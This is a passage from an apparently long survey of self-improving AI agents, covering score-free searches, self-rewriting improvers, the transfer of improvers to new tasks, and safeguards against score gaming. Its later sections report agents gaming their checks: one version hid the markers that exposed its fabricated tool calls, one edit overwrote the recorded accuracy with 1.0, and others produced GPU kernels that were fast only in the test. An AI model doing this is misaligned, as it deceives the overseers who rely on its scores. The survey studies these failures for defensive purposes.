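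With DeepSeek V4 models, SelfSearch cost $4.03. Its two final agents both solved 86.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 81.7%, and scored 73.0% and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 65.2%. Yang and colleagues also ran two searches, costing $7.90 and $8.59, that used scores on ten SWE-bench tasks. The resulting agents solved 86.4% and 81.8% of the other 110 tasks, compared with 87.3% for both SelfSearch agents. Ten tasks give a very noisy score, so this comparison shows that SelfSearch can compete with a poorly informed search, but not how it would do against HGM with 800 tests.

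Yang and colleagues tested whether the improver gets better by having the starting agent make every edit in one version of the experiment. In another, the agent edited itself but couldn't read the earlier records. The scores are averages of the two final agents' results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
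| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full system does best with both sets of models, but it leads the fixed improver by only 1.7 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, or about 2 and 3.5 tasks per agent. One agent's score on 120 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and each figure comes from a single search, so this is weak evidence that it helps to let the improver itself improve.

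### Combining changes by reading the code

Like SelfSearch, Ren and colleagues' ELITE uses no benchmark scores, but in each round it tries seven changes on separate copies of the parent and combines the compatible ones.

In one round, the parent's command-line tool timed out on long output and didn't report the exit code, which shows whether a command failed. One copy added the exit code, and another fixed how the tool read long output. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct exit code. Building on only one of the copies would have lost the other's fix.

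These results are averages over three runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and no method used the other two benchmarks that way.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
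| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

ELITE finished slightly behind on SWE-bench Pro, but the other methods had an advantage there because they chose their agents using the same 60 tasks. On the other benchmarks, the DGM and HGM barely improved on the starting agent or did slightly worse. Selecting by score apparently kept changes that suited the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Ren and colleagues kept the seven copies, but instead of combining them, they tested each on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and built on the one with the best score. This took 210 tests per round. The final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, better than ELITE, but only 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. The experiment was run only once, and the other two test sets have only 50 tasks each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

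### What a search loses without scores

Without scores, a search can't detect a change that runs properly but makes the agent worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, ELITE accepted five new versions, and performance fell twice. One of the DeepSeek agents from SelfSearch dropped from 68.3% to 66.7% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Such a search also can't detect when further rounds have stopped helping.

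SelfSearch also cannot choose between its final agents. Its two GPT agents scored 55.1% and 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and nothing in the search showed which was better. Testing the final agents solves this cheaply. Running both on all 89 tasks cost about $3.70, based on the per-task costs that Yang and colleagues report, compared with $6.52 for the search.

Both systems also depend on the agent's job being programming. Editing its own code is good practice for fixing other people's code, and a model can judge much of a tool's quality by reading it. A customer-service agent's code could run without errors while its prompt misstates the refund policy, and probably only tests on customer requests would reveal the mistake.

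A language-model judge offers a compromise. In the system that Fu and colleagues built, a judge compares the code of each new version with up to ten strong earlier ones, without seeing any task results. A statistical model then gives each version a strength θ, such that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The search ranks agents by strength and by test score, then combines the two ranks to choose parents, with a penalty for agents it has already used often. It tests promising versions first. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, against $6 for the 50-exercise test. The search reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark with 30 new versions, while the DGM reached 30.7% with 80. Three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Part of the gain may come from a different improver model, since the one in the original DGM run was no longer available.

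The judge probably shouldn't replace tests entirely. When Ren and colleagues chose among ELITE's seven copies using only this kind of judge, the final agent scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Pro but 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent.

### When each rule is worth its cost

Always building on the best scorer is reasonable when a search lasts only a few rounds, because each lineage has little history to learn from. The DGM's rule is a simple choice for longer searches, but its score term has a fixed midpoint of 50%, which suits weak agents. Agents that score 80% and 95% get score terms of 0.95 and 0.99, so the rule barely favors the better one. *Hyperagents* avoids this by comparing each agent with the average of the three best in the archive.

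HGM makes the most sense when the budget allows hundreds of tests and the test tasks closely resemble the agent's real work. With fewer tests, most clades contain only one or two agents, so HGM's estimate is little more than the agent's own score. Comparing runs, as the Mendel Gödel Machine does, is worth trying in any search that already stores them, if the improver can diagnose failures and different agents have attempted some of the same tasks.

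For a coding agent with no representative tests, or with tests that take hours each, ELITE currently has the best evidence among the methods that don't use scores. A user with $50 and a good set of tasks could run ELITE several times and spend the remaining money on testing the final agents.

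## Letting the agent rewrite the way it improves itself

Most of the searches described so far keep at least part of the improvement procedure fixed. HGM uses a formula to choose parents, and in the DGM a separate model, o1, decides what each agent should change. But an improvement procedure is mostly code and prompts, which an agent can edit like any other software.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

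Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied a short improvement program to its own code. In STOP, an improver I takes a solution s (a piece of code), a utility function u that scores solutions, and a language model L. It returns a new solution, which ought to score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first version, called the seed improver, asks the model for several better versions of s, scores each one with u, and returns the best. Because the seed improver is also a piece of code, it can take the place of s. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

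û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

D is a set of practice tasks, so an improver's meta-utility is the average score of the solutions it produces. In each round, the current improver works on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Suppose the seed improver produces solutions that score 0.6 and 0.5 on two practice tasks, giving it a meta-utility of 0.55. It then prompts the model for better versions of its own code. One of these versions produces solutions that score 0.7 and 0.5, so its meta-utility is 0.60 and it becomes the improver for the next round. Like the DGM, STOP assumes that a program good at improving other code will also be good at improving itself.

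The main practice task was a puzzle about ten-bit strings. Each string has a label that depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse. The model never saw the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it couldn't build in a solution.

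GPT-4 mostly proposed well-known search algorithms. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and tries to improve each one. Others included genetic algorithms, methods that improve one function at a time, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as the search goes on. Many of the genetic algorithms were useless because they changed random characters in the code, while the better ones used the model to make the changes.

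Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks it had not practised on.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Cutting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
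| Bit puzzle with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version beat the seed improver on all five new tasks. Part of the gain may come from using more of the allowed model calls, since the seed improver generates one batch of candidates and stops, while the improved versions typically keep refining them. On the original puzzle, a hand-written program that repeated the seed improver's step until it had used all the allowed calls scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the seed improver, but the five new tasks have no such baseline.

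Weaker models made the improver worse. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, but only 12% of its 25 runs gained 3% or more, and its average score fell. One strategy it proposed was to replace random text in a few lines of the solution, which did little harm to short solutions but broke the improver's longer code. In other runs, most of the new improvers damaged whatever they worked on, so the best one was one that accidentally returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. With the open model Mixtral, scores fell more slowly because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

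### Gödel Agent

STOP's improver works on tasks but is separate from the solutions it produces. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put both in one running program, with the update rule

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

where π is the code that solves the tasks, I is the improver, r is the latest score and g is the goal, such as the highest possible accuracy. The agent reads its own functions from the computer's memory and replaces them while the program is running.

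On the four question-answering benchmarks from ADAS, again with GPT-3.5 answering the questions, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% in maths, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. Its lead on the other three was 1.5 points or less. Meta Agent Search beat Gödel Agent's maths score when it started with an empty archive, reaching 67.5%. A version of Gödel Agent without restrictions scored 90.6%, mainly because it started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o.

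An agent that edits its improver while running can also break it. Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it needed to make further changes, and 14 ended with a worse score than they started with. They didn't test separately whether the later improvers were better than the first one.

### Hyperagents

The DGM uses benchmark scores as a sign of skill at self-modification, which makes sense only when the benchmark tests programming. If the task were to judge research papers, the DGM would favour parents that judge papers well, but these may be bad at editing software. The score would no longer be evidence of skill at self-modification, and getting better at the task would not make an agent better at modifying itself. The DGM's fixed prompt for o1 is also written for coding.

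The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* replaces this design with one that doesn't need the two skills to match. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver, and the improver can edit both. The resulting system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps the DGM's archive but drops the o1 step, and the improver chooses what to change instead.

The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. Its improver is a model with a command line and a file editor, and its main instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. It can rewrite that instruction, add tools or memory, and change how it reads the results. If a child has a better improver, that improver makes the next change whenever the system picks the child as a parent.

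The underlying model, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations and time limit per iteration stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed. Fixing these keeps different runs comparable.

### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

The researchers ran each method five times and report medians with 95% confidence intervals. On Polyglot, using the same models as the DGM and the same 80 iterations, DGM-H raised its score on the training tasks from 14.0% to 34.0% (30.0% to 38.0%). On the full benchmark, it rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1% to 28.0%), while the DGM had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM-H therefore gained slightly more but finished lower, a respectable result for a system not designed specifically for coding.

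The other two tasks are further from programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. DGM-H worked on both tasks in the same run of 100 iterations. The scores below are for held-out tasks, with intervals in brackets.

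| Method | Paper review, accuracy | Robotics, score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 59.0% (57.0–65.0) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with a fixed improver | 0% (0–13.0) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0% (0–56.0) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM-H | 71.0% (59.0–75.0) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

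An accuracy of zero on a yes-or-no question means that the agent gave its answers in the wrong format, not that it misjudged every paper.

DGM-H did much better than the original DGM and the versions with a fixed improver or no archive. The researchers also compared it with a customised DGM, whose diagnosis prompt they had rewritten to cover the new tasks. DGM-H's median was higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the two are equally good, because the test could easily miss a real difference of moderate size. It was a paired test with five runs per method, which can give a p-value below 0.05 only if it is one-sided and one method does better in all five pairs. The result does support the claim that an automatic procedure can do about as well as one that people adapted by hand.

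In robotics, DGM-H's agents almost always got the robot to jump, while those from the customised DGM often got it only to stand. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To score higher, it has to crouch and jump, so the reward function has to encourage it to lower its body first.

### What the improver changed about itself

Several of the improver's edits gave it a better record of its own work. It wrote code to summarise earlier evaluations, track scores from one version to the next, and save notes to a file that later versions could read. One set of notes compares three paper reviewers. Version 55 had 63% accuracy but accepted only a quarter of the papers. Version 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance between accepting and rejecting. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver wrote that the previous version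 had overcorrected, and recommended combining version 55's strict standards with version 64's balance.

Another addition warned the improver when nearly all predictions were the same. In one case, the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the warning and a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. The improver also adjusted its instructions to the number of iterations left, suggesting large changes early in the run and cautious ones near the end.

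It also recorded that prompts telling the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical" had not worked reliably, so the improver switched to a checklist of weaknesses followed by rules for accepting or rejecting a paper. Many of these lessons would be useful for other tasks too.

### Improvement@k and the transfer to mathematics

To test this, the researchers took improvers from the paper-review and robotics runs and had them improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent must give each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades.

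They measured each improver by improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M gets a starting task agent A and may produce up to k new agents from it and its descendants. If A* is the new agent with the best validation score, and E is the score on held-out tasks, then

imp@k = E(A*) − E(A)

M can't modify itself during the test, so the measure reflects its skill at the start and not what it learns along the way. The researchers used k = 50.

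They didn't simply transfer the agent with the highest score. Like HGM, they judged agents by their descendants, using the growth score

G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent has two children that score 10 and 5 points more than it does, and a grandchild that scores 20 points more. Its growth score is (6 + 3 + 7.2)/3 = 5.4. The discount gives less credit for improvements that came later, since other agents in between may have been responsible for them.

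The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0 (interval 0.0 to 0.130). Agents transferred from the customised DGM also had a median of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010). Agents transferred from DGM-H had a median of 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630).

The gain could have come from a better starting point rather than a better improver, because the researchers had transferred both parts of the hyperagent, the improver and the task agent. The transferred task agent scored zero on mathematics grading at first, but it might have contained useful parts, such as code for handling errors, that made it easier to improve.

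The November version includes an experiment that separates the two. From each transferred agent's history, the researchers removed either the code changes affecting the task agent or those affecting the improver, then repeated the test with each part on its own.

| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
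| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The improver alone produced almost the whole gain in all five runs. The task agent helped a lot in one run and little or not at all in the others. This is strong evidence that DGM-H's improvers had become better at improving agents, and that the skill carried over to a new task. Such evidence is rare. Chen and colleagues found that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improver had compared an earlier and a later one from the same starting point at a matched budget. The DGM-H comparison matched the number of iterations but not the amount of computation, and an evolved improver can make more model calls per iteration, up to the time limit.

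### Limits to the gains

A transferred improver seems to help mostly by giving a faster start. The researchers also ran the full DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, letting the improver change. It reached 64.0% (55.0% to 72.0%) when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 61.0% (51.0% to 68.0%) when it started from the original one, which is not a significant difference. The transferred improvers had already reached 63.0% after 50 iterations without changing themselves, so running four times as many iterations and letting the improver change added only about one point.

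Another run started with a strong human-written grading prompt and a transferred improver. The grader's score rose from 67.0% to 70.0% on the held-out tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. The new grader was better at recognising solutions that deserved partial credit, which the old one had often marked as completely right or wrong.

In a smaller experiment, the agent could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, the agent soon came up with a version of a standard method that favours high-scoring agents but adds a bonus for agents that have rarely been chosen. The average score on paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the usual hand-written rule. None of the differences was significant, so there is no evidence yet that letting the agent change this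 rule helps.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason, and that a system might keep improving for longer if its tasks changed along with it. A 100-iteration run on paper review and robotics used about 84 million tokens, about 33 million for self-modification and the rest for testing.

### AIDE²

The improvers in DGM-H started from almost nothing. The company Weco instead used its mature commercial agent to rewrite a pared-down version of an older research agent, AIDE. Weco announced the system on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's blog post *AIDE²* (2026), and a full paper followed in September. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer agent that spent eight days rewriting an inner one. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Weco, which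 sells a research agent of this kind and raised $8 million in 2025, according to a company profile by AI Engineer. Weco therefore has a commercial interest in the result, and it also built the baseline agent.

The inner agent is an automated researcher. It receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains, and it tries out changes until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It sees only a public score while it works. The outer agent's job is to make the inner agent better at this. It edits the inner agent's code, and the system grades the new version a by

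g(a) = (1/T) Σ private score of the solution that a returns for task t

where T is the number of tasks. The private scores come from data that the inner agent never sees. As in SICA, the best version so far is always the next one to be edited. The private data made a real difference to the choice: about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores.

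The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had tuned for two years, scored 0.749. In two more full runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

Calling this recursive self-improvement overstates it. The outer agent, Weco's production agent using Claude Opus 4.7, did not change during the run. The inner agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, got better at research but did not rewrite itself. In that respect AIDE² resembles ADAS more than DGM-H. Comparing eight days with two years is also misleading, because the outer agent, which wrote the rewrites, was itself the product of those two years.

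### External benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the results on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research problems in machine learning. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model. The ± figures are standard errors.

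| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Tuned by people | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains were not limited to the tasks used for selection. Its lead over the human-tuned agent is less consistent. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-tuned agent was a weak baseline there because it did no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about the size of the errors or smaller. The weather result covers only one task, but it is promising because the final agent found nearly the same solution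 in all three runs, while the human-tuned agent found a comparable one in at most one run.

The two rewrites accepted after step 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. Most of the general improvement had come earlier.

Much of the gain probably comes from better use of the budget. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which grew longer and more expensive as it worked. The final agent instead uses a short summary, plus up to three recent error messages when at least 15% of its attempts have failed. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the starting agent's. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. The final agent also divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits or complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its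 best solution. The starting agent nearly always refined the same line of solutions.

The outer agent added a rule that lowers the score of any candidate far from the median of the best ones, to avoid choosing a lucky result. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the external benchmarks, it never changed which candidate the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one of them failed. The repair was legitimate, but part of the rise in the grade may come from it rather than from better research. The final agent hacked its rewards less often than the starting one.

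The improved scaffold helped stronger models too, at least on ALE-Bench. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting one. Some of this difference may be due to a basic fault in the starting scaffold, since 48 of its 300 runs in this comparison stopped early when the prompt exceeded the model's input limit. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

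### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran one experiment in which an improved agent became the improver. They call it the ignition test, because self-improvement can speed up only if the agents it produces are better at running the improvement loop than the agent that produced them. They used the agent from step 47 as the improver in three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent in another three. All six runs began by improving the step-47 agent.

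The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. It does show that an agent selected only for its research skill could take over as improver without an obvious loss.

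The test also sets a harder standard than *Hyperagents*, which compared its evolved improvers with a first version that had little more than a one-line instruction. This test used Weco's product, which had two years of work behind it, as the baseline. A comparison with AIDE²'s own starting agent in the outer role would show whether the rewrites had made the agent a better improver at all, even if it was not yet better than Weco's product. More runs would also help, but they are slow. At the pace of the original run, the six runs of the ignition test would take about 24 days if done one after another.

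## Keeping the agent from gaming its score

Most of the loops described so far use a score to choose which edits to build on, but a score can rise without the agent improving, which is called reward hacking. In a single task, the damage is limited. For example, a coding agent might write a special case for the one input it knows the tests use, which produces one bad patch that a reviewer can reject.

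A self-modifying agent can pass the same trick on to its descendants. Suppose an edit makes an agent record some failed tasks as passes, raising its development score from 40% to 60%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, it is now about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an agent at 40% with the same number of children. Its children inherit the edit and the false 20-point gain, which can outweigh a real 5-point improvement elsewhere in the archive when the next parents are chosen.

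An agent can game its score without anyone intending it, because a search that tries many edits will come across rare ones that inflate the score by accident. If one edit in 100 does this, a run of 80 edits has a 55% chance of producing at least one, and the selection rule will favour it.

Longer searches also seem to produce more hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three frontier models in five agent setups. The agents tried to improve programs using one set of tests and could not see a second set. On KernelBench, where the task is to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), 73.8% of the attempts raised the visible score without a real gain on the hidden tests, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The share of hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These agents were rewriting other programs rather than themselves, but a self-modification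 run is also a long search against a fixed set of tests. The figures probably include ordinary overfitting as well as cheating.

### The made-up tool calls

The clearest example comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). When its input gets very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, the made-up result showed six tests passing, although the model had run nothing.

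Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could remove this fault. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. It earned the first point if its log contained no made-up tool calls, and only then could it earn the second, by using tools in every call to the model. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text indicated a made-up call.

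Version 96 averaged 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging, then tried several remedies, such as deleting tool output from the text when no tool had run. Version 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had changed the log format so that the markers no longer appeared, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still make up tool calls, but the checking code could no longer detect them.

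The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. The agent couldn't see the checking code while it was modifying itself, so it may not have known how the edit would affect the score, but the search would have rewarded the edit whether or not the agent knew.

Zhang and colleagues report that hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking code. They give no rates, so it is unclear how much hiding the code helped. Hiding it did not stop the perfect-scoring hack, because the agent's own software produced the markers that the checker relied on. A safer design would have had the sandbox record each tool call outside the repository that the agent could edit.

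### GPU code that is fast only in the test

AIDE², the system in which Weco's production agent rewrote a simpler research agent, had a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues had several versions of the simpler agent speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each do one part of a neural network's computation. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network.

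They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but crashed during training or kept less than half of that speed-up. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training program, with three runs of each agent. The figures below are the shares that counted as hacking. The July figures come from Weco's first announcement, as reported by Noqta.

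| Agent | July announcement | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63% | 55% |
| After step 47 | – | 39% |
| After step 85 (final) | 34% | 32% |
| Tuned by people | 42% | 39% |

The September figures are better to use, because the paper states the counting rule and the number of combinations. They correspond to a drop from 21 combinations to 12. The drop is probably real, although combinations that share a kernel aren't independent. The final agent beats the human-tuned one by only three combinations, which could easily be luck.

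The rate has to be read alongside the speed-ups, since an agent that never made a kernel faster would score 0%. It also doesn't show whether an agent meant to game the test, because a kernel honestly tuned for the test's input might also lose its advantage in a real program. Every agent stopped after 20 steps, so the rates might be higher in longer runs.

Nothing in AIDE²'s loop penalised hacking directly, and GPU kernels were not among the tasks used for selection. The most plausible explanation is that the loop chose agents by their private scores, so an agent that was good only at raising public scores had no advantage. Whenever the model writes code, the final agent also reminds it that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. If the code is nearly empty, the agent makes the model try again.

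Noqta credits the reduction in hacking to these two additions and a third, the rule against lucky outliers. The outlier rule is an unlikely cause, since it never affected the agent's choices on outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. Removing one addition at a time and repeating the GPU test would help show which ones did.

### An audit of the agents' edits

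Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in the agent's edits. In their opening example, most of the edits are harmless, but two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

Each case is classified by the job of the code where the fault occurs and by the obligation that the edit breaks. The job can be execution (running a version), evaluation (scoring it), selection (deciding which versions to keep), recording (storing the results) or propagation (passing code, notes or results to later rounds).

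| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows the procedure set for it |
| Authorisation and access | The agent uses only what it has permission to use |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files and data stay intact |
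| Provenance | Each result belongs to the version and run it is attributed to |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing |

The edit that saves an accuracy of 1.0 is a failure of representational fidelity in recording.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audit the published records of earlier systems, one round of changes at a time.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings in the final best agent |
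|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. ADAS has no entry because its records don't show which version came from which. In ScientistOne, an automated research system that doesn't evolve its own scaffold, 29.6% of rounds had a finding.

In the DGM and Hyperagents, some problems that entered during the first ten rounds were also still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Selection by score works against an edit only if the edit lowers the score, so problems that don't lower it would be expected to last. AFlow's runs were much shorter and had little time to accumulate problems, and some of its final workflows had none.

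### How far to trust the audit

The rates depend on the judgment of one model, Luna. To test it, Wang and colleagues planted edits in real code changes. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote the edits in pairs, one tampering and one harmless, with both edits in a pair sharing the same location and apparent purpose. Luna detected 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

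A false-alarm rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to single edits, while the audit counts whole rounds. If a round contains n harmless edits and Luna judges each one independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

This comes to 28% for 5 edits, 62% for 15 and 86% for 30. A run with 15 such edits per round and no tampering would therefore have findings in 62% of its rounds, almost exactly the DGM's rate.

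The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the planted harmless edits were made to resemble tampering and most real edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the tampering edits, which would make the reported rates too low. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main paper doesn't report how many held up. Until someone publishes that figure, the rates are poor estimates of how common tampering is. AFlow's rate may be low partly because its changes are small, with only one modification per round.

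The breakdown by type is even less reliable. Luna assigned 59% of its Hyperagents findings to evaluation code and 30% of its DGM findings to recording. But on the planted edits, it identified the right job in only 40.2% of cases and the right obligation in 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong.

The "tampering" label here also depends only on the code before and after a change, not on why the model made it or whether the score rose. An accidental bug that leaves failed runs out of a log can therefore count as tampering. An edit to evaluation code may not affect the official score. Hyperagents kept its official evaluator fixed, but its improvers wrote a lot of their own code for summarising and tracking results, so some of the findings may be faults in that code.

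Both the DGM and Hyperagents improved on tasks outside their searches, with scoring that the agents didn't control, so it would be wrong to conclude from the audit that most of their gains were fake. The audit's findings are better treated as a list of edits for someone to check.

### When the evaluator changes too

A fixed evaluator is harder to set up when no test exists. Research papers, unlike programs, can't be run to see whether they are good. A language model can act as the reviewer, but a writing agent may then learn to raise that reviewer's scores without writing better papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) improve the reviewer in the same search as the writer.

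A reviewer that changes could also start to give high scores too easily, so the system tests it against a fixed set of human decisions. The search is divided into epochs, and in each epoch one frozen reviewer scores every writer. Meanwhile, the search creates new reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better at matching those human decisions.

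The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy:

estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

A reviewer that gets 9 of 10 papers right has an estimate of about 64%, while one that gets 80 of 100 right has about 73%. The second ranks higher because 10 papers are too few to justify much confidence in the first.

When a reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it but keeps the agents' code. In a comparison run that kept the scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement (the old and new orders had a correlation of at least 0.90), so the old reviewer's scores would have continued to guide the search.

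Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the reference set, a new reviewer can be at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. With a measurement error of 3 points, it could be at most 6 points less accurate.

This guarantee covers only human-written papers like those in the reference set, and the most serious bias involved AI-written ones. In a comparison search with fixed evaluators, the best reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones, and it agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

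Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which is unknown because no human reviewed the AI papers. The new reviewer is also too strict overall, since people had accepted half of the human papers in the set.

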